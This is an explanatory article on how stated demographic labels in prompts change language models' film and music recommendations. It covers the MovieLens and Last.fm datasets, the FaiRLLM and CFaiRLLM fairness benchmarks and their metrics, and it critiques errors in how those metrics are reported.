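# How Stated and Implied Demographics Change Language Models' Predictions of Movie and Music Taste

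## What the tests ask and the data they use

A recommender system predicts which items a person will like and shows them the likeliest ones. The usual method, collaborative filtering, uses a large table of users and items. If many people who played one album also played another, the system suggests the second album to listeners who know only the first. More recently, researchers have tried describing the person to a chat model such as GPT-4o in ordinary words and asking it for a list of films or songs. The model has no table of users, so it relies on what it learned about films, songs and audiences in training and on the description in the prompt.

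A prompt can describe the person with a demographic label, meaning a phrase that states the user's group ("a 25-34 year old male clerk"), or with an interaction history, meaning the films or songs the user has already watched, rated or played. That gives four versions of one request:

- Recommend ten films.
- Recommend ten films for a self-employed woman aged 25 to 30.
- Recommend ten films for someone who has watched *Titanic* and *Pather Panchali*.
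- Recommend ten films for a self-employed woman aged 25 to 30 who has watched *Titanic* and *Pather Panchali*.

The wordings are adapted from examples in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*. In that paper, Saha and Choudhury (2025) tested all four kinds of prompt and had the model pick from 50 candidate titles each time. A neutral prompt has no demographic label. The first version is the neutral counterpart of the second, and the third of the fourth. The prompts in each pair have the same user and history and differ only in the label.

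*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compares the third version with the fourth, using a label that combines three attributes. Its results therefore measure what a label adds to a history, not what a label does alone.

### Three questions and two measures

Studies of these prompts often conflate three questions. The first is whether the list changes when a label is added or changed. This is label sensitivity, and the experimenter can measure it from the lists alone. The second is whether the label makes the predictions more accurate. Testing this requires records of real people and a held-out item, which is something the person chose that the experimenter hides from the model and uses to check its prediction. The third is whether the predictions are equally accurate across groups. The difference in accuracy between two groups is the group gap, and a model can have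 one even if no prompt mentions a group.

A common measure for label sensitivity is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two lists of length *n* share *s* items, the overlap is *s* / (2*n* − *s*). When lists partly overlap, this score is lower than the fraction of each list that is shared. For example, two lists of 20 with a Jaccard overlap of 0.49 share about 13 items (0.49 × 40 / 1.49), or about two thirds of each list. The measure also ignores order, so a list and its reverse score 1.

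The hit rate, HR@10, measures accuracy as the share of users whose held-out item appears among the model's ten recommendations. Rampisela and colleagues tested 620 MovieLens users. The open model GLM-4-9B reached 0.377 from history alone, or about 234 users, and 0.358 with gender, age and occupation in the prompt, or about 222. The difference of twelve users could well be due to chance. Hit rates from different experiments are also hard to compare. If a model has to choose from 50 candidates, ten random picks will include a particular film a fifth of the time. Rampisela and colleagues supplied no candidates and only told the model which release years to stay within, which makes a hit harder to get. However, they also held out a set of later choices for each user and counted a match with any of them, which raises the chance of a hit.

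An invented example shows how much the three answers can differ. Ana, Beth, Carl and David each have one held-out film. Three imaginary models each recommend ten films per person twice, first without the person's gender in the prompt and then with it.

Without the label, Model A's lists include Ana's and Carl's films. Adding the label changes every title, and the new lists include Beth's and David's films but not Ana's or Carl's. Model B's lists are the same with or without the label and include Carl's and David's films. Model C has the same results as Model A without the label, but adding it replaces only one title in each list. For Beth and David, the new title is the right film.

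| | Jaccard overlap, neutral against labelled | Hit rate, neutral | Hit rate, labelled | Labelled hit rate, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| Model C | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 / 1 |

A test that measured only overlap would raise concerns about Model A but not Model B, even though Model B does not help the women. The label helps only in Model C, whose lists hardly change.

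A group gap compares averages, so it can be zero even when recommendation quality differs widely between individuals. Rampisela and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone gets equally good recommendations. For GLM-4-9B on MovieLens, given only users' histories, the index was 0.130 between demographic groups and 0.705 between individual users. The index between individuals is high partly because the task is hard. It rises when most users get a list of ten with no relevant movies and only a few get a good one.

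Film ratings give a decent reason to expect demographic labels to help. *Near Optimal Best Arm Identification for Clustered Bandits* (2025), a paper on algorithms that find the best option by sampling, tests its algorithms on MovieLens ratings. The test uses 316 films with at least 30 ratings in each of six age bands, and every band has a different favourite. The highest-rated film was *The Usual Suspects* among users aged 18 to 24 and *To Kill a Mockingbird* among those aged 56 and over. A tiny difference in average rating can decide first place, so these results show that tastes differ by age but not that they differ by much.

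Stating a user's age and gender may add little, though, if their history already hints at both. In *Social Knowledge for Cross-Domain User Preference Modeling*, Lotan, Solomon and colleagues (2026) studied Twitter users and the popular accounts they follow, and found that preferences correlate with age, gender and education. When they gave GPT-4o 12 names that a user liked, with no demographic label, it ranked other names 13 percent better than a single popularity ranking used for everybody.

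### Two senses of generalisation

"Generalisation across user groups" can mean two things. For Saha and Choudhury, a model generalises if its predictions remain good as the group becomes smaller and more specific. For example, the group might narrow from all women to women aged 25 to 30, then to self-employed women of that age, then to those among them who have watched *Titanic* and *Pather Panchali*, and eventually to one person. A model that has learned only broad stereotypes may do well on the larger groups and fail on the smaller ones. Saha and Choudhury track this with entropy, a measure of how widely a group's real choices are spread.

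The other sense is equal accuracy for different groups, such as women and men, or Brazilians and Poles. *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021) measures the gap between groups by averaging the accuracy score within each group, taking the absolute difference for every pair of groups, and averaging those differences. If men average 0.5 and women 0.3, the gap is 0.2. If a third group averaged 0.4, the differences would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the gap would be about 0.13.

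Neither kind of generalisation guarantees the other. A model could predict equally well for men and women overall but predict badly for narrower groups within each, such as retired male farmers. It could also predict well for narrow groups of young Americans but badly for narrow groups of anyone else.

### MovieLens-1M

Most of the film experiments use MovieLens-1M, a set of ratings from a film recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. The set dates from February 2003, according to GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), and holds 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. Each person rated at least 20 films from one to five whole stars. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details* lists 3,706 films with at least one rating and dates the last rating to the end of February 2003. Its counts imply that about 57 percent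 of ratings are fours or fives, so these are largely records of films people liked.

The dataset lists each user's gender, one of seven age bands from "Under 18" to "56+", and one of 21 occupation codes, which include "farmer", "homemaker" and "other". Users volunteered these details, and GroupLens warns that nobody checked them. Men outnumber women by about five to two.

Researchers keep using MovieLens-1M despite its age because it includes users' age, gender and occupation alongside their film ratings. The larger MovieLens-10M has no demographic information, according to GroupLens' *ml 10m README*. But the ratings in MovieLens-1M reflect the tastes of people who joined the website in 2000, and the files have been on the open web so long that a model may have been trained on them.

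Combining attributes also quickly divides six thousand users into small groups. Saha and Choudhury dropped users whose occupation was "other" and kept only combinations of age, gender and occupation with at least 30 members. Rampisela and colleagues merged the occupations into working and non-working and the ages into three bands, but their 620 test users still fell into 12 groups of between two and 279 people. The hit rate for a group of two can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so any gap that involves such a group is mostly noise.

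### The Last.fm sets

Music experiments use data from Last.fm, a site that records what its members play rather than how they rate it. A play is weaker evidence of liking than a five-star rating, although repeated plays provide some evidence. The data have no equivalent of a one-star rating to show dislike. Several versions of the dataset exist, and they differ greatly in size.

| Set | Users | What it records | Period |
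|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm-1K | 992 | 19.15 million plays of individual songs | up to May 2009 |
| Last.fm-360K | 359,347 | 17.56 million totals, one per user and artist | no dates for the plays |
| LFM-1b | 120,322 | 1.09 billion plays | 2005 to August 2014 |
| LFM-2b | the same 120,322 | 2.01 billion plays | 2005 to March 2020 |

All four datasets can include a user's gender, age and country. Music Technology Group's *lastfm Music Recommendation Dataset* (2010) documents the two older ones, in which any of these fields may be empty. The newer ones also have gaps, and in LFM-2b fewer than half the users have a usable gender or age. LFM-2b is no longer available for download because of licence issues, according to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *LFM-2b Dataset*.

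Users who fill in their profiles are mostly male and young. In LFM-2b, Melchiorre and colleagues counted 39,969 men and 15,802 women, and about four in five of those with a known age were under 30. Men also outnumber women in Last.fm-360K, which *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) describes as 67 percent men, 24 percent women and 9 percent users of unstated gender. LFM-2b has 10,255 users from the United States, more than twice as many as from Russia, the next country. Many other countries have few users each, so experimenters have to group them, and a test of "country" on these data is often a test of continent. Saha and Choudhury, who seem to have used the set of roughly 1,000 users, kept only Europe, North America, South America and the United Kingdom, and only listeners with at least 5,000 plays.

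Gender and country are also correlated with how mainstream a person's listening is. *Utilizing Human Memory Processes to Model Genre Preferences for Personalized Music Recommendations* (Kowald, Lex and Schedl, 2020) compares three groups of 1,000 LFM-1b users, chosen by how closely their listening matched that of all users in the dataset. Men made up 74 percent of the niche group and 65 percent of the mainstream group, while the share of Americans was 14 percent in the niche group and 22 percent in the mainstream group. Russians, Poles and Japanese were common only in the niche group. But "mainstream" here means close to what LFM-1b users as a whole play, so a fan of Japanese chart hits presumably counts as a niche listener.

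Results from Last.fm may not fully carry over to other listeners. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier LFM-2b study of whether recommenders push people towards or away from music from their own country. The biases were different in data from a global streaming service, and in both datasets they changed with model settings that the earlier study had not explored.

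### What conventional recommenders do with the same people

Unequal accuracy on these data predates chat models. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared accuracy by age and gender on one film set and one music set. They found differences on both, though accuracy was not always higher for the larger group. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* followed up with MovieLens-1M and Last.fm-360K, where the recommender performed better for men, younger users and people from well-represented countries. Differences in how much people used the service and how popular their choices were explained a good part of this.

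Melchiorre and colleagues give the most detailed figures for music. They trained five personalised algorithms on a subset of LFM-2b and scored them with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct items appear nearer the top of a list of ten. All five did better for men. The most accurate, a linear method called SLIM, scored 0.378 for men and 0.315 for women, and the more accurate algorithms generally had wider gaps. Recommending the same most popular tracks to everyone scored very poorly, but very slightly better for women.

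Melchiorre and colleagues tested whether the shortage of women in the training data explained the gap between men and women by duplicating women's records until the two groups were the same size. SLIM's gap only fell from 0.063 to 0.060. One likely reason is that duplicating records does not lengthen anyone's history. In their data, the average man had 153 distinct tracks and the average woman 101. The test gave the algorithm 80 percent of each person's tracks and hid the rest, so for men it had both more input and more hidden tracks to predict. Experiments with language models usually cap the history. Rampisela and colleagues, for example, use ten recent items plus up to ten worked examples. Such a cap removes most of the heavy listener's advantage in the input, but heavy listeners still have more hidden tracks to predict.

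## Naming the user's group in a request for songs or films

The simplest test of whether a demographic label changes a model's predictions needs no user data. The experimenter invents a fan, asks a chat model what the fan might like, then asks again with the fan's gender, race or religion in the request. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) turned this test into a benchmark, FaiRLLM, in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* Many later tests reuse the benchmark's prompts or scores.

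The neutral prompt begins "I am a fan of [name]" and then asks for a list of titles. The labelled prompt is identical except that it adds the user's group before "fan", as in "I am a female fan of [name]". The name serves as an interaction history containing only one singer or director.

For music, Zhang and colleagues took the 500 most popular singers from a list of MTV's top artists. For films, they took the 500 directors with the most popular titles on IMDb, meaning titles with over 2,000 reviews and a rating above 7. They wanted names that were probably in the model's training data, so the results offer little evidence about fans of obscure artists.

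The labels cover eight attributes: age, country, gender, continent, occupation, race, religion and body type (which the paper calls "physics"). The labels for race, for example, are African American, black, white and yellow. Zhang and colleagues combined every name with every label and asked ChatGPT to recommend 20 titles for each combination. They set the temperature to zero so that repeating a request should give much the same list. At that setting, the model always takes the most likely next word instead of sampling.

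### From pairs of lists to one score

The procedure has three steps:

1. Get the model's 20 titles for each neutral prompt.
2. Insert each label into that prompt and get 20 titles for each labelled version.
3. Compute the similarity between each labelled list and the neutral list for the same singer or director.

Averaging over the 500 names gives one similarity for each label *a*, written Sim(*a*). Zhang and colleagues then measure unfairness by how much these averages differ from label to label. The sensitive-to-neutral similarity range, SNSR, is the gap between the two extremes:

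SNSR = highest Sim(*a*) − lowest Sim(*a*)

The second score, SNSV, uses all the labels. Its name stands for sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance, but it is really a standard deviation. For *n* labels whose similarities average *m*:

SNSV = √( Σ (Sim(*a*) − *m*)² / *n* )

Suppose four labels have average similarities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.30. The SNSR is 0.20. The mean is 0.425, the squared differences from it add up to 0.0225, and the SNSV is √(0.0225 / 4), or 0.075. If an attribute has only two labels, the SNSV is always half the SNSR.

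### How much ChatGPT's lists changed

Each range below shows ChatGPT's average similarity, measured by Jaccard overlap, from the label with the lowest average to the label with the highest.

| Attribute | Films, range | Films, SNSR | Music, range | Music, SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.380–0.573 | 0.193 | 0.745–0.792 | 0.048 |
| Race | 0.325–0.491 | 0.166 | 0.737–0.754 | 0.017 |
| Continent | 0.434–0.573 | 0.139 | 0.743–0.792 | 0.049 |
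| Gender | 0.459–0.545 | 0.087 | 0.762–0.780 | 0.018 |
| Religion | 0.341–0.406 | 0.065 | 0.650–0.706 | 0.055 |
| Occupation | 0.459–0.512 | 0.052 | 0.756–0.797 | 0.041 |
| Age | 0.512–0.541 | 0.029 | 0.774–0.788 | 0.014 |
| Body type | 0.533–0.540 | 0.008 | 0.797–0.801 | 0.003 |

For race in films, the averages correspond to about 10 shared titles out of 20 at the low end and 13 at the high end. In music, religion has the widest range, but its averages correspond to about 16 and 17 shared songs out of 20, a difference of less than one song before rounding.

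The label may have changed music recommendations less because a model can answer a request that names a singer with that singer's songs, whatever the label. Few directors have made 20 films, so the model has to fill the list with films by other directors, and the label can influence which ones it picks.

Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough upper limit can be calculated. For any one director, the difference in overlap between two labels lies between −1 and 1, so its average over 500 directors has a standard error of at most 0.045. The race gap in films is 3.7 times that limit, so the choice of directors is not a plausible explanation for it. The gap for body type could easily be due to chance.

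But even the body-type labels changed about six of the 20 films. ChatGPT seems unlikely to strongly associate being thin with particular film tastes, so some of this change is probably prompt noise, meaning changes that any extra word in the request might cause. FaiRLLM doesn't include a meaningless label that would help measure this noise.

The researchers also shortened the lists to check whether the pattern depended on length. The differences remained, and the order of the labels mostly stayed the same. They write that, in most cases, the labels with the least similar lists belonged to groups that also face disadvantage in society. Among the continent labels, "African" had the least similar lists.

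Two further tests looked at continent alone. In one, the researchers misspelled "African" as "Afrian" and "Africcan", and "American" as "Amerian" and "Americcan". The misspelled African labels again gave lists less similar to the neutral list than the American ones did. ChatGPT apparently recognised the words despite the errors, which makes it less likely that the result depends on exact spelling, although four misspellings are a small sample.

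The other test used prompts written in Chinese. "African" and "Asian" still scored lower than "American". Overlap in films fell sharply for every label because ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English titles at random. A comparison of titles would presumably count the same film as two if one list used its Chinese title and the other its English title, so part of the drop reflects the language of the titles rather than the choice of films.

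### Two measures that take account of order

Jaccard overlap ignores order, so Zhang and colleagues also report two measures that account for it. In SERP\*, each title in the labelled list that also appears in the neutral list scores points for its position: 20 for first place, 19 for second, and so on down to 1. Dividing the total by the maximum of 210 should give 1 for identical lists. PRAG\* counts the pairs of titles in the labelled list that have the same order in the neutral list. A title missing from the neutral list is ranked below all the titles in it.

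The reported SERP\* values do not fit this formula. For body type in music, the average Jaccard overlap is 0.80, or about 18 shared songs out of 20. Even if the two unshared songs ranked first and second, SERP\* would be (210 − 39) / 210, or 0.81. Overlap varies between lists, but an average of 0.80 still requires an average SERP\* of at least about 0.78, and the paper reports 0.25.

A constant factor of roughly a quarter in the calculation would explain this. CVS Health's *Recommendation Metrics* documents the LangFair software library, which includes the FaiRLLM measures. Its example has similarly low SERP scores, with a maximum of 0.29 compared with 0.82 for Jaccard overlap. A constant factor would not change which labels score lowest, but it would make every SERP\* range about a quarter of its correct size.

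An early version of the paper calculated PRAG\* with a divisor of *K*(*K* + 1), where *K* is the length of the list. With 20 titles, that limits the score to 190 / 420, or about 0.45, but the paper reported values near 0.88. The current version divides by *K*(*K* − 1) / 2, which raises the maximum to 1 and removes the conflict. LangFair's example has a PRAG of only 0.38, which is consistent with the old divisor, so anyone comparing PRAG scores needs to know which formula produced them. Jaccard overlap has neither problem and is the safest of the three metrics to interpret.

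The measure also affects which attributes look worst. Zhang and colleagues rank attributes by the SNSV of PRAG\*, which puts race, country, continent and religion at the top for films. Ranking by the SNSR of Jaccard overlap instead puts country first and gender above religion.

### What a low SNSR can hide

SNSR compares labels with each other, so it doesn't measure how much they change the lists overall. It is zero if women's and men's lists both have an average overlap of 0.9 with the neutral list, which means the labels replaced about one title in 20. It is also zero if both average overlaps are 0.2, which means the labels replaced about 13 titles in 20.

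FaiRLLM's own film results contain a milder case. Every religion label changed the recommendations more than any gender label did. The religion label that changed the lists least had an overlap of 0.406, while the gender label that changed them most had an overlap of 0.459. Yet religion has a lower SNSR than gender, 0.065 against 0.087, which makes it look safer to mention.

*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), which tests three small open models on job and news recommendations, reports a more extreme case. For news with age labels, the unfairness scores were close to zero because the labelled lists had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones. The paper also tested adding instructions against bias to the prompt. With one of them, the SNSV for age labels in job recommendations fell from 0.208 to 0.054 in a Llama model. This may not be an improvement, because SNSV can fall either when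 the lowest similarities rise or when the highest ones drop.

SNSR also doesn't measure how the labelled lists differ from one another. For example, suppose the neutral list has 20 films. The women's list has the first ten of these plus ten romances, and the men's list has the other ten plus ten war films. Each list has an overlap of 0.33 with the neutral list, so the SNSR is zero, even though the women's and men's lists have no films in common.

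One remedy is to report the change for each label directly. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025), which covers users the system knows almost nothing about, defines bias as one minus the similarity to the neutral list. The two groups at 0.9 have a bias of 0.1, and the two at 0.2 have a bias of 0.8. By this definition, a model is unbiased only if it gives exactly the same list whatever the label, which is a much stricter standard than FaiRLLM's requirement that all labels change the list by the same amount.

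### Unfair treatment or personalisation

Zhang and colleagues prefer equal similarity to no change at all because many people do not want to tell a chatbot their race or religion, and everyone who withholds it gets the neutral list. If that list closely matches what the model would recommend to an American but not what it would recommend to an African, the default already favours Americans. They therefore define fairness as the absence of prejudice or favouritism when the model lacks the sensitive information. They acknowledge that this differs from the usual approach to group fairness, which compares the recommendations or their quality across groups.

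The argument holds only if the labelled list reflects reasonably well what people in the group want, but that list could instead be a stereotype. An African fan of a pop singer might want the same songs as any other fan, in which case the neutral list is the better one for that person. Low similarity between the lists is compatible with either possibility, so a developer can't tell from it which list to fix.

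FaiRLLM cannot show whether the added titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced, because its fans are imaginary. They have no viewing or listening history from which to hold out an item and test the recommendations.

The main criticism in *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and di Noia, 2024) is that comparing lists with and without a sensitive attribute implicitly treats every difference as bias, when some changes may be personalisation that suits the user's real preferences. *FairEvalLLM* (Deldjoo, 2024) accordingly lists sensitivity to user attributes as only one dimension of fairness and discusses the benefit to users as another.

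The criticism is slightly unfair to FaiRLLM, which penalises unequal change between groups rather than all change. But it does apply to the inference that a group is disadvantaged because its lists changed more. If Germans' film tastes were further from the model's default recommendations than Britons' tastes, an excellent recommender would have a high SNSR.

Whether a difference is acceptable depends partly on the product. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), the paper behind LangFair, recommends the similarity measures only where the developer wants the same recommendations regardless of group. Where recommendations may differ, as with gender-specific product categories, it holds that the fairness concern does not apply. Films and songs fall between these cases, because tastes differ by age, as the MovieLens favourites show, but few people would want a service to choose their films by race.

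Some changes can be recognized as bad without preference data. *FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user with no label asks for science fiction and gets *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a "Mid-Eastern female professor" gets *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*. Neither of the professor's films is science fiction, so the label has overridden the request. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a test could count such failures without knowing anyone's taste.

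For most changes, only scoring the recommendations against real people's choices can settle the matter. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) takes a step towards this by reporting SNSR alongside a "Neutral Gap", the group gap under neutral prompts. It also notes that SNSR is small when a label shifts every group alike, and that differences between lists are not by themselves evidence of discrimination. This reading is more cautious than Zhang and colleagues', and better given what SNSR measures.

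### The 2026 repeat on Gemini

The original results apply to ChatGPT as it was in 2023. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, February 2026) reports a similar test of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024.

The researchers kept the template, the eight attributes and the temperature of zero, but enlarged most of the rest of the test. They used 1,000 artists and 1,000 directors, and had Gemini recommend 25 titles instead of 20. They selected half the directors with a stricter popularity filter, which required at least 5,000 reviews and an average rating of at least 7.5, and picked the other half by hand for diversity. Some prompts combined a race or gender with an occupation. The language test used French instead of Chinese, and a new set of prompts described the user's personality.

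The Jaccard SNSR values for Gemini were:

| Attribute | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Continent | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| Occupation | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| Country | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Race | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Body type | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Gender | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Age | 0.033 | 0.054 |

Religion had the widest range for both music and films. For music, the four attributes with the widest ranges were the same as ChatGPT's, in the same order. For films, country and race, which ranked at the top for ChatGPT, dropped to the middle, and religion rose from fifth to first. The paper's abstract gives an SNSR of 0.1363 as its main result, which is the figure for continent in music and is well below the one for religion.

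The SNSR for religion in music was 0.055 for ChatGPT and 0.348 for Gemini, but this doesn't show that Gemini is about six times as unfair, because the names and the length of the lists changed along with the model. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that direct comparisons like this one, between papers with different set-ups, may mislead.

All 32 of the SERP\* and PRAG\* scores that Sah and colleagues report for Gemini's film recommendations are identical, to four decimal places, to those that Zhang and colleagues report for ChatGPT's music recommendations. Two different models recommending different things in lists of different lengths would not produce identical scores by chance. Most likely, somebody copied the older figures into the new table by mistake.

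The Jaccard figures do not match the older ones, and some of them cannot be right. The paper lists two gender labels, "a male" and "a female", so the SNSV for gender should be half the SNSR. For music, that would be about 0.019, but the paper reports 0.012. Body type also has two labels, and its SNSV for films is 0.017, while half its SNSR is 0.020. Either the list of labels is incomplete or the calculations contain errors.

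The written discussion adds to the confusion by listing race, country, continent and religion as the leading attributes for films. That was the finding for ChatGPT, but it contradicts the Gemini figures. The large religion effect may well be real, but it needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on its size.

The 2026 paper probably reuses data from *FairEval*, a 2025 paper by the same team that tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and ChatGPT 4o. *FairEval* reported a largest SNSR of 34.79 percent, which is exactly the 2026 paper's figure for religion in music.

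The misspelling and language tests gave much the same results as before. Misspelling "African" as "Afrian" or "Africcan" widened the gap, and "African" and "Asian" stayed below "American" when the prompts were in French. Gemini sometimes mixed French and English in its film lists, which again makes the overlap hard to interpret.

*FairEval* scores the personality prompts with a measure called PAFS, which is based on the similarity between each personality's list and the neutral list. PAFS is one minus the average distance of these similarities from their mean. The paper reports values of up to 0.9969 for ChatGPT 4o and 0.9997 for Gemini as signs of consistent treatment. But PAFS has the same weakness as SNSR. If every personality label replaced nearly the whole list, all the similarities would be low and alike, and the score would still be close to 1.

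In their 2026 paper, Sah and colleagues also say they will measure uncertainty through predictive entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers and low when it concentrates it on a few. But they report no entropy values for Gemini's recommendations, so they do not show whether Gemini was less certain about the groups whose lists changed most. The evidence on uncertainty comes from other studies, chiefly Kweon and colleagues (2025), who found that small changes to a prompt could alter recommendations a great deal and that higher entropy went with less accurate rankings.

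## Scoring recommendations against what users liked

Deldjoo and di Noia used the records of 150 real MovieLens-1M users, rather than FaiRLLM's imaginary fans, and hid part of each record from the model. Their framework, CFaiRLLM, first compares the neutral and labelled lists directly, as Zhang and colleagues did. It then compares them again, counting only the films that the user chose. The labels state the user's gender, age group (teen, young or adult) or both.

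### How the prompt describes the user

The detailed version of the prompt has up to four parts:

1. An optional label, such as "The user is a Female Teen."
2. A summary of the genres the user mostly likes and the years the films span.
3. Ten films from the user's history, with their genres and the user's ratings.
4. A request for ten films that the user will enjoy.

MovieLens-1M has an average of 166 ratings per user, and long histories often exceeded the model's input limit. The researchers therefore tried three ways to choose the ten films. The first was random sampling. The second, top-rated sampling, used the films the user rated highest, on the assumption that these best represent the user's taste. The third, recent sampling, used the latest films in the user's history, in case the user's taste had changed.

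A program then matches each recommended title to the MovieLens catalogue, allowing for small differences in wording.

### What true preference alignment measures

Deldjoo and di Noia call their second comparison "true preference alignment". They calculate it as follows:

1. Take the neutral list and the labelled list for one user.
2. Delete every film that is not in the user's held-out data, which contains about 25 films per user on average.
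3. Compute the Jaccard overlap between the two shortened lists.
4. Average the result over each group, and take the SNSR across groups.

They illustrate the idea with a user who likes comedies and action films. Adding "female" to the neutral prompt changes most of the recommendations but keeps both correct ones, so they consider the result fair. Adding "teen" and "female" produces a list much closer to the neutral one but loses both correct films, so they consider it unfair. If the lists were compared only by their similarity to the neutral one, the second result would be rated fairer.

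This distinction is sensible, but the score doesn't fully capture it because the score measures whether the two lists contain the same correct films, not which list contains more of them.

Suppose Nina's neutral list of ten films has one correct film. Adding "female" keeps four of the ten, including the correct one, and two of the six new films are also correct. The new list's similarity to the neutral list is only 4/16, or 0.25, but it has three correct films instead of one. Adding "male" also keeps four of Mark's ten films, but his correct films fall from three to one.

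| Measure | Nina | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap with the neutral list | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True preference alignment | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correct films, neutral to labelled | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 |
| At least one correct film, neutral to labelled | yes to yes | yes to yes |

Both labels look harmful when judged by overlap. True preference alignment is also low for both, because each user's two lists share only one of the three correct films. If Nina and Mark each represented a group, the SNSR would be zero on either measure, which would suggest that the labels affect women and men equally. The hit rate would not reveal the problem either, because every list contains at least one correct film. Only the count of correct films shows that the label improved Nina's recommendations and worsened Mark's.

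The score can be zero even when a label improves the recommendations. If Nina's neutral list had no correct films and her labelled list had three, the two lists would have no correct films in common.

### The MovieLens scores

These are the Jaccard results for profiles built from recent films. Each range goes from the lowest-scoring group to the highest.

| Label | Overlap with neutral list | SNSR | True preference alignment | SNSR |
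|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.592–0.634 | 0.042 | 0.038–0.046 | 0.009 |
| Age | 0.592–0.656 | 0.064 | 0.036–0.066 | 0.030 |
| Both | 0.462–0.607 | 0.144 | 0.016–0.083 | 0.067 |

Deldjoo and di Noia conclude that unfairness is about ten times lower when they take users' real preferences into account, but in this table SNSR falls by a factor of between two and five. Even that drop doesn't show less unfairness, because all the scores have fallen too. SNSR can't exceed the highest group's score, so if no group scores above 0.083, SNSR can't either. In relative terms, the gap for the combined label grows. The highest group's score is 1.3 times the lowest group's for overlap with the neutral list, and about five times for true preference alignment.

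The scores are low mostly because the task is hard. Presumably, many users get no correct film in one or both lists, which makes their alignment score zero or undefined. The averages depend on the few users for whom the model recommended the same correct film in both lists.

The problem is worse for PRAG, the order-sensitive measure, because it compares pairs of films. With recent films and a gender label, men's true preference alignment on PRAG was 0.018 and women's was zero. Deldjoo and di Noia take such zeros as evidence that labels can lead to completely misaligned recommendations for women. But the fractions in their results imply a sample of 109 men and 41 women, so the men's score is equivalent to two perfect scores. If women had the same success rate, a sample of 41 would still score zero almost half the time.

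How the ten films were chosen had a much larger effect than any label. With random sampling, the overlap between the gender-labeled and neutral lists was about 0.17 for both men and women, or roughly three shared films out of ten. With top-rated sampling, it was 0.68 for men and 0.61 for women, or about eight shared films. Deldjoo and di Noia suggest that a poorly chosen profile makes the model rely more on stereotypes.

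Another possibility is that the program drew ten new random films for each prompt. The histories would then differ as well as the labels, so the lists would change even if the model ignored the label. Top-rated and recent sampling would mostly avoid this problem because they select much the same films each time. Anyone repeating the experiment should draw the random films once per user and reuse them.

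Random sampling also has the lowest SNSR for gender, at 0.001, even though it changed the lists most. The researchers acknowledge this and find that no sampling method is fairest on every measure.

### Do combined labels widen the gap?

Deldjoo and di Noia report that stating gender and age together produces larger gaps than stating either alone. The SNSRs for overlap seem to support this. With top-rated films, they are 0.064 for gender, 0.079 for age and 0.129 for both.

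But these figures aren't directly comparable. The gender figure is the difference between two groups, while the combined figure is the difference between the highest and lowest of six, and the extremes tend to be further apart when there are more groups. If groups of equal size differ only by chance, the expected range among six is about 2.2 times the expected difference between two. The combined groups are also smaller, which adds noise. Their sizes, again worked out from the fractions, range from 57 young men to seven teenage women, with 26 young women and eight adult women in between. A doubling from 0.064 to 0.129 is therefore about what chance alone could produce.

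A better test keeps the six groups the same and changes only the label. The paper's detailed results make this possible for true preference alignment. On Jaccard overlap with top-rated films, the SNSR across the six groups is 0.074 with the gender label, 0.088 with age and 0.094 with both. The combined label still has the widest gap, but only just. On PRAG it has the narrowest:

| Films in the profile | Gender label | Age label | Both |
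|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Top-rated | 0.143 | 0.183 | 0.108 |
| Recent | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

There are only seven teenage women, so a perfect score from one of them adds 0.143 to the group's average, which is the whole gap in two of the cells. The MovieLens results therefore don't establish that combining attributes makes recommendations less fair.

Combining gender and age seems to change the recommendations more than either label alone. For top-rated profiles, the average overlap with the neutral list, weighted by group size, is 0.66 with gender, 0.64 with age and 0.56 with both, a drop from about eight shared films to about seven. Some of this drop could be prompt noise, since the combined label adds more words.

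The 2025 journal version adds Last.fm and reports that the gaps are wider in music. It presents these results in a chart and prose, without a table of values, so readers can't repeat the six-group test for music. The difference in the number of groups could also widen the gaps in music.

### Counting gains and losses separately

A framework from the same research group comes closer to the distinction that Nina and Mark illustrate. Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, argue that a fairness test must state what benefit it measures and which list it uses as a reference. They then compute the change in benefit:

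Δ*B* = *B*(list being tested) − *B*(reference list)

Δ*B* is positive when the label helped and negative when it hurt. The unfairness score is the difference between the groups' changes, for example δ = Δ*B*(men) − Δ*B*(women). If a label raises men's benefit by 0.12 and lowers women's by 0.15, δ is 0.27 in favour of men.
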